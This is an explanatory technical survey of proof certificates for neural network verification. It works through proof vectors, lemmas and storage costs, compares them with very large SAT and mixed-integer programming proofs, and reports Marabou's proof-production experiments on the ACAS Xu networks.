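# The size and checking cost of certificates for neural network verification

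## What a certificate contains and how its cost is measured

Neural network verification uses mathematical methods to decide whether a trained network can ever produce a stated kind of bad output. Testing tries only some inputs, while a verifier covers all of the infinitely many inputs in a given range. A *complete* verifier can in principle always settle the question. In practice, verifiers can give wrong answers because they are large programs and calculate with rounded floating-point numbers. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) reports that two of the leading verifiers have about 20,000 lines of code each, and cites competitions in which a verifier declared a property proven although a counterexample existed.

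A certificate, which many papers call a proof, is a file or data structure that lets a separate and much simpler program, the checker, confirm the verifier's answer. It is meant to remove the need to trust the verifier. Recording, storing and checking a certificate all take computing resources, and where those resources go depends on what the certificate contains.

### A query and its two answers

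A neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The networks in this literature mostly use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(b) = max(b, 0). A ReLU neuron is *active* and outputs b when its input b is positive; otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs zero. Once the phase of every neuron (active or inactive) is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input.

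A verification problem, or query, consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and the bad output to rule out. The answer is SAT if some allowed input produces the bad output, and UNSAT, the answer a safety engineer hopes for, if none does.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network as its running example. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three ReLU neurons and one output, y. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂. Its output goes to the second neuron with weight −2 and to the third with weight 1, and y is the second neuron's output plus twice the third's. The question is whether y can reach 2 when both inputs lie between 1 and 2. The input (2, 1) shows that it can, because the three neurons output 1, 0 and 1, so y = 2. Anyone can confirm a SAT answer like this by running the network once.

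The output y cannot be −1 or less, because it is the sum of two outputs that are never negative. Running the network does not prove this, even on a million inputs. For a network of realistic size, a quick look at the weights does not settle such a question either, and no known form of certificate stays short for every UNSAT query.

### Case splits and the proof tree

The verifiers discussed here reach UNSAT by combining linear programming with case splits. The verifier first ignores the ReLU functions and uses a linear solver to check whether the remaining equations and bounds have a solution. If they have none, the query is UNSAT. If the solver finds a solution that also respects every ReLU, the query is SAT. Otherwise, the verifier picks one neuron and splits the query in two, assuming the neuron is active in one half and inactive in the other. It then repeats the process on each half.

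*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced certificates for this procedure. Its example is a network with two ReLU neurons in a row. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The second receives −2 times the first neuron's output and outputs y. Any y from 0.25 to 0.5 is a bad output.

- If the first neuron is inactive, x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0. The input bounds make it at least 1, so this half is UNSAT.
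- If the first neuron is active, the verifier splits again, on the second neuron. Should that one be inactive, y is 0, which is below 0.25.
- Should both be active, the second neuron receives −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2. An active neuron needs an input of at least 0.

The record of these splits, with a reason for UNSAT at every leaf, is the *proof tree*. This one has two splits and three leaves. Each split adds one leaf, so a tree always has one more leaf than it has splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of such a certificate depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Verifiers therefore split as rarely as they can and spend much effort deriving tighter bounds, which may show that a neuron has only one possible phase.

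### The proof vector

What is a "reason for UNSAT" in a form that a simple program can check? The query first has to become a list of equations. For each neuron i, let bᵢ be its input and fᵢ its output, and add an auxiliary variable aᵢ for the difference fᵢ − bᵢ, which is never negative. The three-neuron network then gives seven equations in twelve variables:

1. x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
2. 2f₁ + b₂ = 0
3. f₁ − b₃ = 0
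4. f₂ + 2f₃ − y = 0
5. f₁ − b₁ − a₁ = 0
6. f₂ − b₂ − a₂ = 0
7. f₃ − b₃ − a₃ = 0

In matrix form, these equations are A·V = 0, where V is the column of variables and A has one row per equation. The vectors l and u hold each variable's lower and upper bounds. Here the bounds include 1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 2, 0 ≤ fᵢ, and y ≤ −1, which defines the bad output. The ReLU constraints fᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ) are separate from these linear constraints.

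The auxiliary variables affect the size of the certificate because they let a case split change only bounds. The active phase gets bᵢ ≥ 0 and aᵢ ≤ 0, and the inactive phase gets bᵢ ≤ 0 and fᵢ ≤ 0. In the 2022 version, an active phase added the equation fᵢ = bᵢ, so A gained rows deeper in the tree.

The reason at a leaf is a *proof vector* w, with one multiplier for each row of A. Multiply each equation by its entry in w and add the results. This gives a single weighted sum of the variables,

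w·A·V = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ now stand for all the variables in V. Its largest possible value within the bounds comes from taking the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative one. If this largest value is below zero, the linear part is UNSAT. The argument is short: any solution would make every equation true, so the weighted sum would have to be exactly 0, and within the bounds it cannot get that high.

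This is a variant of Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities. The converse also holds, so whenever the linear part has no solution, a suitable w exists, and the linear solver can construct it while it runs. Some papers therefore call w a "Farkas vector", while *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) calls it a "contradiction vector".

### Lemmas

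Proof vectors cover only what follows from the equations, but a verifier derives some bounds from the ReLU function instead. Suppose that f = ReLU(b), with b ≤ 7 and f ≤ 5. Then b ≤ 5, because b never exceeds f, a property of the ReLU that is not encoded in A. The certificate records such a step as a *lemma*, which consists of the starting bound, a proof vector for that bound, the ReLU rule applied, and the new bound. The lemma holds at the node of the tree where the verifier derived it and at all nodes below it.

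### One certificate checked by hand

For the query y ≤ −1, Isac and colleagues give a certificate with a single node, no splits and two lemmas.

One lemma concerns the second neuron. Equation 2 gives b₂ = −2f₁, and f₁ ≥ 0, so b₂ ≤ 0. This makes the neuron inactive, so f₂ ≤ 0. The other lemma concerns the third neuron. Equation 4 gives f₃ = ½y − ½f₂, which is at most −½ because y ≤ −1 and f₂ ≥ 0. An active neuron cannot have an output that low, so b₃ ≤ 0.

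The proof vector of the leaf is w = (0, 0, −1, −2, 0, 0, 0). It takes equation 3 times −1 and equation 4 times −2, and the sum is

−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y.

| Term | Bound that makes it largest | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| −f₁ | f₁ ≥ 0 | 0 |
| b₃ | b₃ ≤ 0 (from the lemma on the third neuron) | 0 |
| −2f₂ | f₂ ≥ 0 | 0 |
| −4f₃ | f₃ ≥ 0 | 0 |
| 2y | y ≤ −1 | −2 |

The total is −2. A solution would need it to be 0, so there is no solution, and the query is UNSAT.

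A checker for a full certificate first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query. It then walks down the tree, confirms at each inner node that the children are the two phases of one ReLU, updates the bounds, checks the lemmas, and computes one such total at each leaf. Isac and colleagues note that none of this requires division, which makes the checker numerically more stable than the verifier.

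The example also shows that the same query can have certificates of different sizes. The calculation never used f₂ ≤ 0, so the lemma on the second neuron is unnecessary. In fact, neither lemma is needed, because the vector (0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) yields −f₂ − 2f₃ + y, whose largest value is −1, and this settles the query. A certificate's size depends on the path the verifier took and how much of that path it recorded.

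### From vectors to bytes

A *detailed* certificate stores a proof vector for every leaf and every lemma. All these vectors have the same length, namely the number of rows of A. If each entry is an ordinary 8-byte floating-point number and the file keeps the zeros, the size is

**(leaves + lemmas) × rows of A × 8 bytes.**

For the certificate above this gives (1 + 2) × 7 × 8 = 168 bytes. The one-vector alternative takes 56.

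A fully connected network needs two rows (equations) per ReLU neuron and one per output, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 rows in the example. A network with 300 neurons and 5 outputs has about 605 rows before any simplification by the verifier. Each vector takes 4,840 bytes, and a million vectors take 4.8 gigabytes. Certificates grow with the network because each vector gets longer and the tree usually needs more vectors.

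The formula gives a reference size, and actual files can be smaller or larger. It leaves out the tree and the labels of the lemmas, which are small by comparison. More importantly, many entries may be zero and need not be stored. In the example, only 4 of the 21 entries are nonzero, and a file that stores just these, each with a 4-byte position, needs 48 bytes. Text formats increase the size because they use a byte for every digit. Exact arithmetic also increases it, because it replaces rounded numbers with fractions of unlimited length.

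The formula does not apply to *compact* certificates, which store only the case splits. They take less storage but more work to check, because the checker must solve the linear problem at each leaf again. In a 10,000-leaf tree for the 300-neuron network, the leaf vectors alone fill 48 megabytes. A list of the splits that lead to each leaf fills about 2 megabytes, at 15 splits per leaf and 13 characters per split.

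### Four costs

Papers on certificates report four different costs, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

*Production overhead* is the extra running time of the verifier caused by recording, as a percentage of its running time without recording. SAT queries add to it too, because the verifier does not know the answer in advance and builds part of a certificate that it then throws away. Isac and colleagues therefore measure running time over all queries but checking time over only the UNSAT ones. A verifier may also have to give up a fast technique because nobody has worked out how to record its steps. If the baseline lacks the technique as well, the percentage does not include the lost speed. For example, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, describe a verifier that does without the symbolic methods of its fastest competitors because, they say, these are intrinsically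 hard to prove.

*Checking time* is most informative as a ratio to solving time, where a value below 1 means that checking is faster. Hardware can distort this ratio. For example, PICID's parallel configuration solves on 16 cores, while its checker runs on a single thread. Duong and colleagues' main comparison uses a joint limit of 1,000 seconds for solving, recording and checking instead of a ratio.

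*Bytes stored* is the size of the finished file. It determines whether anyone can archive the certificate or send it to a third party, which is a major reason for having one.

*Peak memory* is the most memory that the verifier or the checker uses at any moment. It can exceed the size of the finished certificate, because the verifier in the 2022 design also keeps two vectors for every variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one for its upper bound. Papers seldom report peak memory as a number. They set a limit (16 gigabytes for the larger networks in the minimization experiments; 32 for solving and 64 for checking in the experiments on PICID) and count the queries that fail. The minimization paper averages certificate size over only the queries that all its methods solved, which excludes any query whose certificate exceeded the memory limit under at least one method, so the averages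 probably understate how large certificates get.

"Proof size" means different things in different papers. In the minimization paper, it is the total number of proof vectors for leaves and lemmas. Duong and colleagues use it for the number of sub-proofs, which are the leaves their checker must solve. Elsewhere it means megabytes on disk. These figures can't be converted into one another without the number of rows and the storage format.

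### The usual benchmark

Most measurements of detailed certificates include a set of networks called ACAS Xu, after a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call it the oldest benchmark in the field. Each network takes five values, including the distance to an intruding aircraft, angles and speeds, and returns one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The system's designers also specified properties that the networks should satisfy. One of these properties, Property 3, is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The matching query is whether any input in that situation makes the network give this advice, and UNSAT means that the property holds.

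The ACAS Xu set has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. This gives 300 neurons per network and the 605 rows estimated above. Experiments on certificates typically check four properties on each network, for a total of 180 queries. The shared benchmark lets researchers compare systems across several years, but it is narrow. Its networks are small next to the image classifiers in other benchmarks, some of which have several thousand neurons. Duong and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their evaluation. They argue that its networks have so few inputs that verifiers can solve the queries without splitting on neurons, and in that case the benchmark does not test the proof tree that their certificates record.

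## Terabyte proofs in SAT solving and how they are trimmed

The estimate above puts a million proof vectors for an ACAS Xu network at 4.8 gigabytes. The largest known proof from a SAT solver, a program that decides formulas of propositional logic, is more than 400,000 times that size. Researchers who build SAT solvers had to deal with oversized certificates years before network verifiers produced any, and they have measured the benefits and drawbacks of various remedies.

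### A list of learned clauses

A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables, written as a list of clauses. Each clause is an "or" of literals, which are variables or negated variables. The formula is SAT if some assignment makes every clause true, and UNSAT if none does. When the solver's choices lead to a contradiction, it works out which of them clashed and adds a *learned clause* that rules out that combination. Its proof of UNSAT is the list of learned clauses, in order, ending with the empty clause, which no assignment can make true. A checker can verify each learned clause by reverse unit propagation. It assumes that every literal in the clause is false. An earlier clause may then have only one literal left that can still be true, which forces the value of another variable, and so on. If this chain reaches a clause whose literals are all false, the assumption was impossible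 and the learned clause follows from the earlier clauses.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) illustrates the check with a formula of four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each of the four possible assignments makes one of these clauses false, so the answer is UNSAT. Suppose that a solver takes a slightly roundabout way to this answer and records four steps:

| Step | Learned clause | Hints |
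|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | y | 1, 3 |
| 7 | not y | 2, 4 |
| 8 | empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

In step 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x has to be true. The hints list the clauses in the order the checker uses them.

Trimming starts at the end of the proof and works backward. The empty clause is derived from clauses 3, 4 and 5. Of these, only clause 5 is learned, and it is derived from clauses 1 and 2 of the formula. The backward pass never reaches steps 6 and 7, so a trimming tool drops them. The remaining two steps are the proof in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. The tool can also add an instruction to delete clauses 1 and 2 right after step 5, because no later step uses them.

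The size of a trimmed proof still depends on the path the solver took, because trimming does not search for a better argument. Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other, and if the solver had derived the empty clause from those two, the same procedure would have dropped step 5 and kept three steps instead of two. The same backward pass could be used to remove superfluous lemmas from network certificates.

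### Deletions, backward checking and hints

DRAT, for years the standard proof format in SAT solving, lists the learned clauses without hints. For each one, the checker must search all the current clauses for those that force a value, much as the solver did. The solver also records when it deletes a clause, because otherwise the checker would soon have too many old clauses to search. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, examined a 491-gigabyte proof and found that the number of current clauses never exceeded 0.20% of all the clauses added.

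The standard DRAT checker, DRAT-trim, works backwards, as in the example. It confirms the empty clause, marks the clauses used to derive it, then steps back through the list and checks only marked clauses. This skips much of the work, but checking a large proof still takes about as long as solving the formula, according to *Checking Unsatisfiability Proofs in Parallel* (Manthey and Philipp, 2019).

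LRAT, the format of *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), numbers every clause and gives hints for every step, so an LRAT checker does not have to search. This makes the checker simple enough for researchers to prove correct with a theorem prover. The network verifier PICID also uses the format. At first, solvers could not write the hints. DRAT-trim produced them as a by-product of its check, so the search still took place, but in a separate program that nobody had to trust.

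Both formats also allow steps that do not follow from the earlier clauses but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. These steps, the "RAT" in the formats' names, are useful for exploiting symmetries in a problem, but most proofs today do not use them.

Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) point out in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* that backward checking has to hold the whole proof in memory, which usually takes far more memory than the solver used. Forward checking can delete clauses as it goes and needs no more memory than the solver, but it has to check every step, including steps the proof doesn't need.

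### The record proofs

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, settled an old question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with a² + b² = c². The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Only the impossibility result needs a long proof. Cube-and-conquer first splits the formula into many subproblems, here a million, each with its own list of fixed values for some of the variables, called a *cube*. Splitting took about 21,900 CPU hours and solving the subproblems another 13,200, or about two days on a cluster with 800 cores.

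The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes in the DRAT format and 14 terabytes after heavy compression. Checking it took about 16,000 CPU hours. This is about 0.46 of the full 35,000 hours, but that ratio understates the relative checking time because the total includes splitting, which adds very little to the proof. After splitting, the average subproblem took 48 seconds to solve and 61 to check, a ratio of 1.3. Heule and colleagues also observed that checking time grew slightly faster than solving time. The University of Southern Denmark's *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* describes a later formalisation of all elements of the proof in the theorem prover Coq, including the translation of the question into a formula, a step that in 2016 rested on 19 lines of C code.

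A proof about ten times as large followed a year later. Schur number five is the largest n for which five colours are enough to colour the numbers from 1 to n without giving a, b and a + b the same colour. Heule (2017) showed in *Schur Number Five* that it is 160. The computation took just over 14 CPU years, spread over fewer than three days, and the solver learned 11 trillion clauses while working through the subproblems. The proof occupies 0.88 petabytes as compressed DRAT and 2.18 petabytes as compressed LRAT, so the familiar figure of two petabytes is the compressed size. Heule reports that compression reduced such DRAT proofs to about 45% of their size and LRAT proofs to about 30%, which implies uncompressed sizes of roughly 2 and 7 petabytes.

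This time, checking took more CPU time than solving. DRAT-trim took almost 20.5 CPU years to produce the LRAT version, and a formally verified checker took another 15.6 to check it. The total of 36 CPU years gives a checking ratio of about 2.6.

No proof published up to 2026 appears to be larger. The most similar one shows that among any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line, some six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Heule and Scheucher proved this in *Happy Ending* (2024) with 312,418 subproblems and 180 terabytes of uncompressed LRAT. They estimate that the same proof would have taken 78 terabytes in DRAT, so LRAT's hints and clause numbers more than doubled its size. The whole computation, including checking, took about 17,300 CPU hours. Szeider has since solved the formula again and checked all 174 terabytes of the new certificates. Szeider also confirmed two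 values that Tanbir Ahmed had computed in 2010 for van der Waerden numbers, which concern evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. Confirming the harder one, 312, produced 25.9 terabytes of certificates.

| Problem | Solving (CPU years) | Proof size | Checking (CPU years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | 4.0 | almost 200 TB, DRAT | 1.8 |
| Schur number five, 2017 | 14 | 2.18 PB, compressed LRAT | 36, including conversion to LRAT |
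| Empty hexagon, 2024 | just under 2, including checking | 180 TB, LRAT | included in solving |
| Van der Waerden number 312, 2026 | 0.46 | 25.9 TB, LRAT | 0.12 |

The ratios in the table depend heavily on the tools. The checking ratio fell from 2.6 for Schur number five to 0.27 for the van der Waerden number, where the solver wrote the hints itself. Because the ratios come from different solvers, checkers and machines, we cannot use them to tell how checking cost grows with the difficulty of a problem.

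### Storing less than the whole proof

Heule and colleagues considered even 14 terabytes too much to share, so they published the list of cubes instead. The list specifies how to split the problem, and anyone can use it to regenerate the proof with a solver. Cubes form a tree, so one literal (a variable or its negation) per cube is enough to record them. With a binary encoding and an ordinary compression program, the list came to 68 gigabytes, almost 3,000 times smaller than the DRAT proof. Regenerating the proof takes about 13,000 CPU hours on top of the 16,000 for checking. A compact certificate for a neural network likewise takes less storage but more computation to check.

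Such a certificate also remains available only while someone keeps hosting it. When Szeider looked for the 68-gigabyte archive in August 2026, the project page was still online but the link no longer worked.

Binary encoding alone saves less. It stores numbers in a compact form instead of as text digits. In Szeider's test on a certificate that takes up 276 megabytes as text, it reduced the computing time for a check from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. How well a proof compresses depends on its contents. Heule attributes the different compression rates for Schur number five to the numbers in the files, which are mostly small in DRAT and large in LRAT.

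More recent projects often do not keep their proofs. In *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), a program checks each LRAT proof, computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) and deletes the proof, and the researchers publish only the hashes. Such files accumulate quickly, as one case took a single core just under 20 minutes to solve and produced a proof of 2.05 gibibytes.

Szeider's tool pipes each proof step from the solver to a checker running inside the theorem prover Lean, without writing the proof to disk. A successful check becomes a Lean theorem. For the hexagon, Szeider estimates that checking used about 21% as much computing time as solving. Every certificate passed, but Szeider does not claim the combined theorem, because the version of the tool used for the run recorded its results in a form that cannot be combined. Anyone repeating the check has to solve the whole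 problem again, because no proof file is saved.

Streaming a proof avoids storing it on disk, but checking it can still take a lot of memory. Szeider's checker keeps an array with a slot for every clause it has ever seen, and on the 491-gigabyte proof this array pushed memory use to 23 gigabytes. Periodically removing the empty slots reduced memory use to 3.67 gigabytes but increased computing time by a factor of 1.45.

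Another option is to keep each piece of the proof below a fixed size. For the Ramsey problems R(3,8) and R(3,9), *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025) describes a procedure that splits a subproblem again whenever its proof would exceed 7 gibibytes. Szeider is sceptical of such splitting in general because it can create many more subproblems and interfere with solving.

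### Ordinary problems

Most proofs are much smaller than this. The SAT Competition, in which solvers compete on hundreds of benchmark formulas, is a better guide to the time and memory usually needed. The main track in 2026 allows 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per formula, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, and requires a certificate for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. Participants choose among several checkers listed in SAT Competition's *Output Format*. The competition used to allow more time for checking than for solving, with limits of 20,000 and 5,000 seconds in 2016, according to *Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting* (2016). Much of what solvers record is not useful afterwards. At PB26 (2026), a competition for problems with linear constraints on true/false variables, solvers generated more than 5 terabytes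 of proofs, of which the organisers count 700 gigabytes as useful.

The generous limit for checking reflects how long DRAT proofs take to check. Pollitt and colleagues measured how much time recording and checking proofs added to solving on 127 UNSAT formulas from the 2022 competition. The usual route, in which DRAT-trim converts a DRAT proof to LRAT for a verified checker, added 180% to the solving time. FRAT, an intermediate format in which the solver supplies only some of the hints, added 125%. On one formula from a family that the solver finished in under 10 minutes, filling in the missing hints took nearly 10 hours and turned a 400-megabyte FRAT file into 3.8 gigabytes of LRAT.

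Their own remedy was to make the solver CaDiCaL write complete LRAT proofs. The clauses used to derive a new clause are available when the solver learns it, so recording them takes little extra computation. The total overhead, including trimming time, fell to 30%, which is the basis for the claim in the paper's title. Writing LRAT slowed the solver by about 5% compared with writing DRAT, with both versions sending their output to a null device instead of a disk. Because of this setup, the 5% is not exactly the production overhead defined earlier.

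In the same experiments, trimming often made the proofs two to three times smaller. In one family of Sudoku formulas, 99% of the proof was unnecessary, while some other proofs needed 80% or more of their clauses. This variation makes it hard to predict the saving for a new kind of problem from an average over old ones.

A fast checker can also run alongside the solver with little delay. In *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, Lammich tested a formally verified checker this way on 151 formulas from the 2022 competition. It added about 6% to the computing time and 80% to the memory, and users would have waited 10% longer than without a certificate. An older verified checker, cake_lpr, added 61% to the computing time on the formulas it managed and used 162 times as much memory as the solver. When all the checkers read their proofs from files, one written in ACL2, the theorem prover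 used for the Schur check, took 105 times as long as Lammich's on the formulas it could handle. Since some solvers now also write LRAT directly, these results suggest that checking Schur number five would take much less computing time today than the original 36 CPU years.

Checking is also fast relative to solving for larger files. Szeider reports 294 minutes of solving for a certificate of 58.7 gigabytes. A simple unverified checker took 10.8 minutes, cake_lpr took 43 minutes, and the import into Lean took 54 minutes, so the slowest had a checking ratio of 0.18.

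For parallel solvers, the cost of checking a certificate depends on its format. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) compares two parallel solvers on the same series of algebra problems. Certificates with hints took less time and memory to check than the problems took to solve, whereas DRAT certificates did not. Distributed solvers, whose many processes share learned clauses, can now have a verified checker too. The research group SAtRes (2026) reports in *FMCAD'26* that its checker adds less than 20% to the running time of a system that already uses unverified code to check proofs during solving.

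### Certificates for mixed-integer programs

Mixed-integer programming is closer to neural network verification than SAT solving is, because its proofs contain arithmetic. Its problems have linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Solvers split cases on these variables much as a network verifier splits on neurons. At each leaf, a weighted sum of constraints yields a contradiction or a bound, as a proof vector does. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) presents a certificate format for such problems, VIPR, and tests it with a version of the solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic. The experiments allowed one hour per problem and 10 gigabytes per certificate, and some runs stopped at the size limit. For the rest, checking took significantly less time than solving, and a tightening program, the counterpart of a SAT trimmer, made the files considerably smaller.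 *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) reports an independent check of all 106 certificates from that work, 50 of them for numerically hard problems. Every certificate was valid, and on average this check also took less time than exact SCIP needed to solve the problems and write the certificates. For the current release, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) reports only that the overhead of writing and checking certificates does not exceed the solving time. The certificate also leaves out presolving, the stage in which SCIP simplifies a problem before the search, because the format cannot yet express those steps.

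## Marabou's first certificates: small overhead on collision-avoidance networks

Marabou, an open-source program by researchers at Stanford, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and other universities, was the first neural network verifier to produce certificates. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac and colleagues made it record certificates and measured an average production overhead of 5.7% on the ACAS Xu networks. The overhead is low partly because Marabou stores few unneeded steps. SAT solvers write down every clause they learn, and a trimming tool later removes those that the proof does not need. Marabou avoids much of this surplus by keeping only the latest result for its most frequent kind of step. Another reason for the low overhead seems to be that the baseline was a slower version of Marabou.

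### Where the multipliers come from

Marabou's linear solver uses the Simplex algorithm, which arranges the equations in a table, the *tableau*, where each row expresses one variable in terms of others. It then repeatedly rearranges the tableau by adding multiples of rows to other rows. At each step it has a trial solution that satisfies all the equations but may violate some bounds. It returns UNSAT when some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound.

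The solver gets the multipliers for a proof vector with almost no extra computation. Suppose each original equation has its own extra variable, which has coefficient 1, occurs in no other equation and always equals zero. The coefficients of these variables in any later row are the multipliers that produced the row, so the solver can copy them. For example, if a row is equation 1 minus twice equation 4, its coefficients are 1 for equation 1's extra variable, −2 for equation 4's and 0 for all the others.

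### Two vectors per variable

Contradictions rarely follow from the original bounds alone, so the verifier constantly derives tighter ones, which may tighten the bounds of other variables. Isac and colleagues note that a single Simplex run can include many thousands of such tightenings, many of which play no part in the final contradiction. Storing a proof for each would therefore waste memory.

Marabou instead keeps two vectors for each variable x, L(x) to justify its current lower bound and U(x) to justify its current upper bound. *Ground bounds* come from the query or a case split, while *dynamic bounds* are derived by the solver as it runs. Each vector always shows how to derive the current bound directly from ground bounds, even if the solver reached it through a long chain of dynamic ones. For a ground bound, the vector is all zeros because no equation is needed.

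Suppose that the solver tightens the upper bound of xᵢ with a row that expresses xᵢ as a sum of terms cⱼxⱼ. The new bound is the largest value this sum can take. For the new vector, the solver adds up

- cⱼ · U(xⱼ) for every positive cⱼ,
- cⱼ · L(xⱼ) for every negative cⱼ, and
- the multipliers of the row itself.

For a lower bound, U and L change places.

The paper demonstrates this on the network with two ReLU neurons in a row, where x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. In the branch where both neurons are active, there are five equations:

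1. b₁ = x₁ − x₂
2. b₂ = −2f₁
3. y = f₂
4. f₁ = b₁
5. f₂ = b₂

Three tightenings lead to the contradiction:

| Equation used | New bound | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b₁ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 | L(b₁) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | f₁ ≥ 1 | L(f₁) = L(b₁) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | b₂ ≤ −2 | U(b₂) = −2 · L(f₁) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The second neuron is active in this branch, so b₂ ≥ 0 is a ground bound and L(b₂) is all zeros. The two bounds on b₂ contradict each other, and the leaf's proof vector is U(b₂) − L(b₂) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). This vector gives the sum −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂, whose largest value is −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so the leaf is UNSAT.

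Because the intermediate variables b₁ and f₁ have cancelled out, the checker doesn't need their dynamic bounds, and the leaf stores one vector instead of three. Some leaves don't need a vector. For example, in the branch where the second neuron is inactive, the split sets f₂ to 0 while the query requires it to be at least 0.25, so the certificate only names the variable f₂.

After a case split, the new bounds become ground bounds and their vectors return to zero. The other vectors remain valid, because a split can only tighten ground bounds. For example, suppose the vector for y proves that y is at most the upper bound of x minus the lower bound of z. If those bounds are 4 and 1, y is at most 3. If a split then lowers the upper bound of x to 2, the same vector proves that y is at most 1.

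### How much memory the vectors take

With n variables and m equations, the working store holds 2 · n · m numbers (O(n·m) in the paper), no matter how many times the solver tightens a bound.

For an ACAS Xu network, the later encoding with auxiliary variables has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and three variables for each of the 300 neurons, or 910 variables in total. The tableau has 605 rows, so each vector takes 4,840 bytes. The 1,820 vectors, two per variable, take about 9 megabytes, or about 15 if the tableau's extra variables also get vectors. The 2022 encoding had no auxiliary variables, so its vectors probably took less space. Storing a separate vector for each of 100,000 tightenings would take 484 megabytes.

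This estimate covers one state of the search. When Marabou backtracks from a split, it returns to the earlier ground bounds, and any saved copies of the earlier vectors take extra memory. The scheme also takes some time, since each update combines the vectors of all the variables in one row, although vectors that are still zero add nothing.

### ReLU steps that need a lemma

Steps that rely on the ReLU function need lemmas, unless the neuron is already in its active phase. The equation f = b is then part of the tableau, and an ordinary vector is enough. The 2022 version supports five rules for a neuron with input b and output f:

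| Known bound | New bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ c, with c positive | b ≥ c | Only an active neuron has a positive output |
| b ≥ c, with c positive | f ≥ c | An active neuron outputs its input |
| f ≤ c | b ≤ c | The input never exceeds the output |
| b ≤ c, with c zero or negative | f ≤ 0 | The neuron outputs zero |
| b ≤ c, with c positive | f ≤ c | The output is either zero or b |

The checker accepts only rules from a predefined list, so each new kind of tightening in the verifier also requires an addition to the checker.

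Lemmas limit how much the two-vector scheme can save. Once Marabou stores a lemma, the lemma's bound counts as a ground bound that later vectors may rely on, so Marabou cannot overwrite the lemma's proof vector as it does with linear tightenings. Every lemma therefore adds a vector to the certificate, even if the final contradiction does not need it. In their 2025 paper on proof minimization, Isac and colleagues blame this eager recording of lemmas for the extreme size of certificates. In their runs, the original method often ran out of memory.

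The scheme does not limit the number of leaves either. According to the 2022 paper, a method that always produces certificates of polynomial size would settle a major open question in complexity theory by proving that NP = coNP, which may well be false.

### The experiment on 180 queries

Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on the usual 180 ACAS Xu queries and focused their evaluation on the 113 that it answered UNSAT. The certificates for these 113 queries had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 12,900 per query. Storing a full vector for each leaf in the later encoding would take about 63 megabytes per query. The paper doesn't report the number of lemmas or the size of any certificate.

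The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. A certificate with even one faulty leaf does not establish UNSAT, so only 97 of the 113 queries, or 86%, had a certificate without faults. The chart in Isac and colleagues' conference version shows that nine queries had one faulty leaf, five had two, one had three, and one had 55. The researchers suspect that this last query has numerical problems of its own, such as equations with very small coefficients. One query was also unstable in the 2025 runs, where it either failed certification or ran out of memory.

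A leaf with a faulty vector may still be UNSAT, as the verifier claimed, because rounding errors may have spoiled only the vector. To check, Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver. SMT solvers are general-purpose programs for logical formulas that can include arithmetic, and they typically avoid rounding. cvc5 confirmed that every leaf was UNSAT in less than 20 seconds each, so even the query with 55 faulty leaves needed less than 19 minutes of extra solving. Isac and colleagues also report in their talk slides that all of Marabou's answers on the benchmark were correct, including those with a faulty proof.

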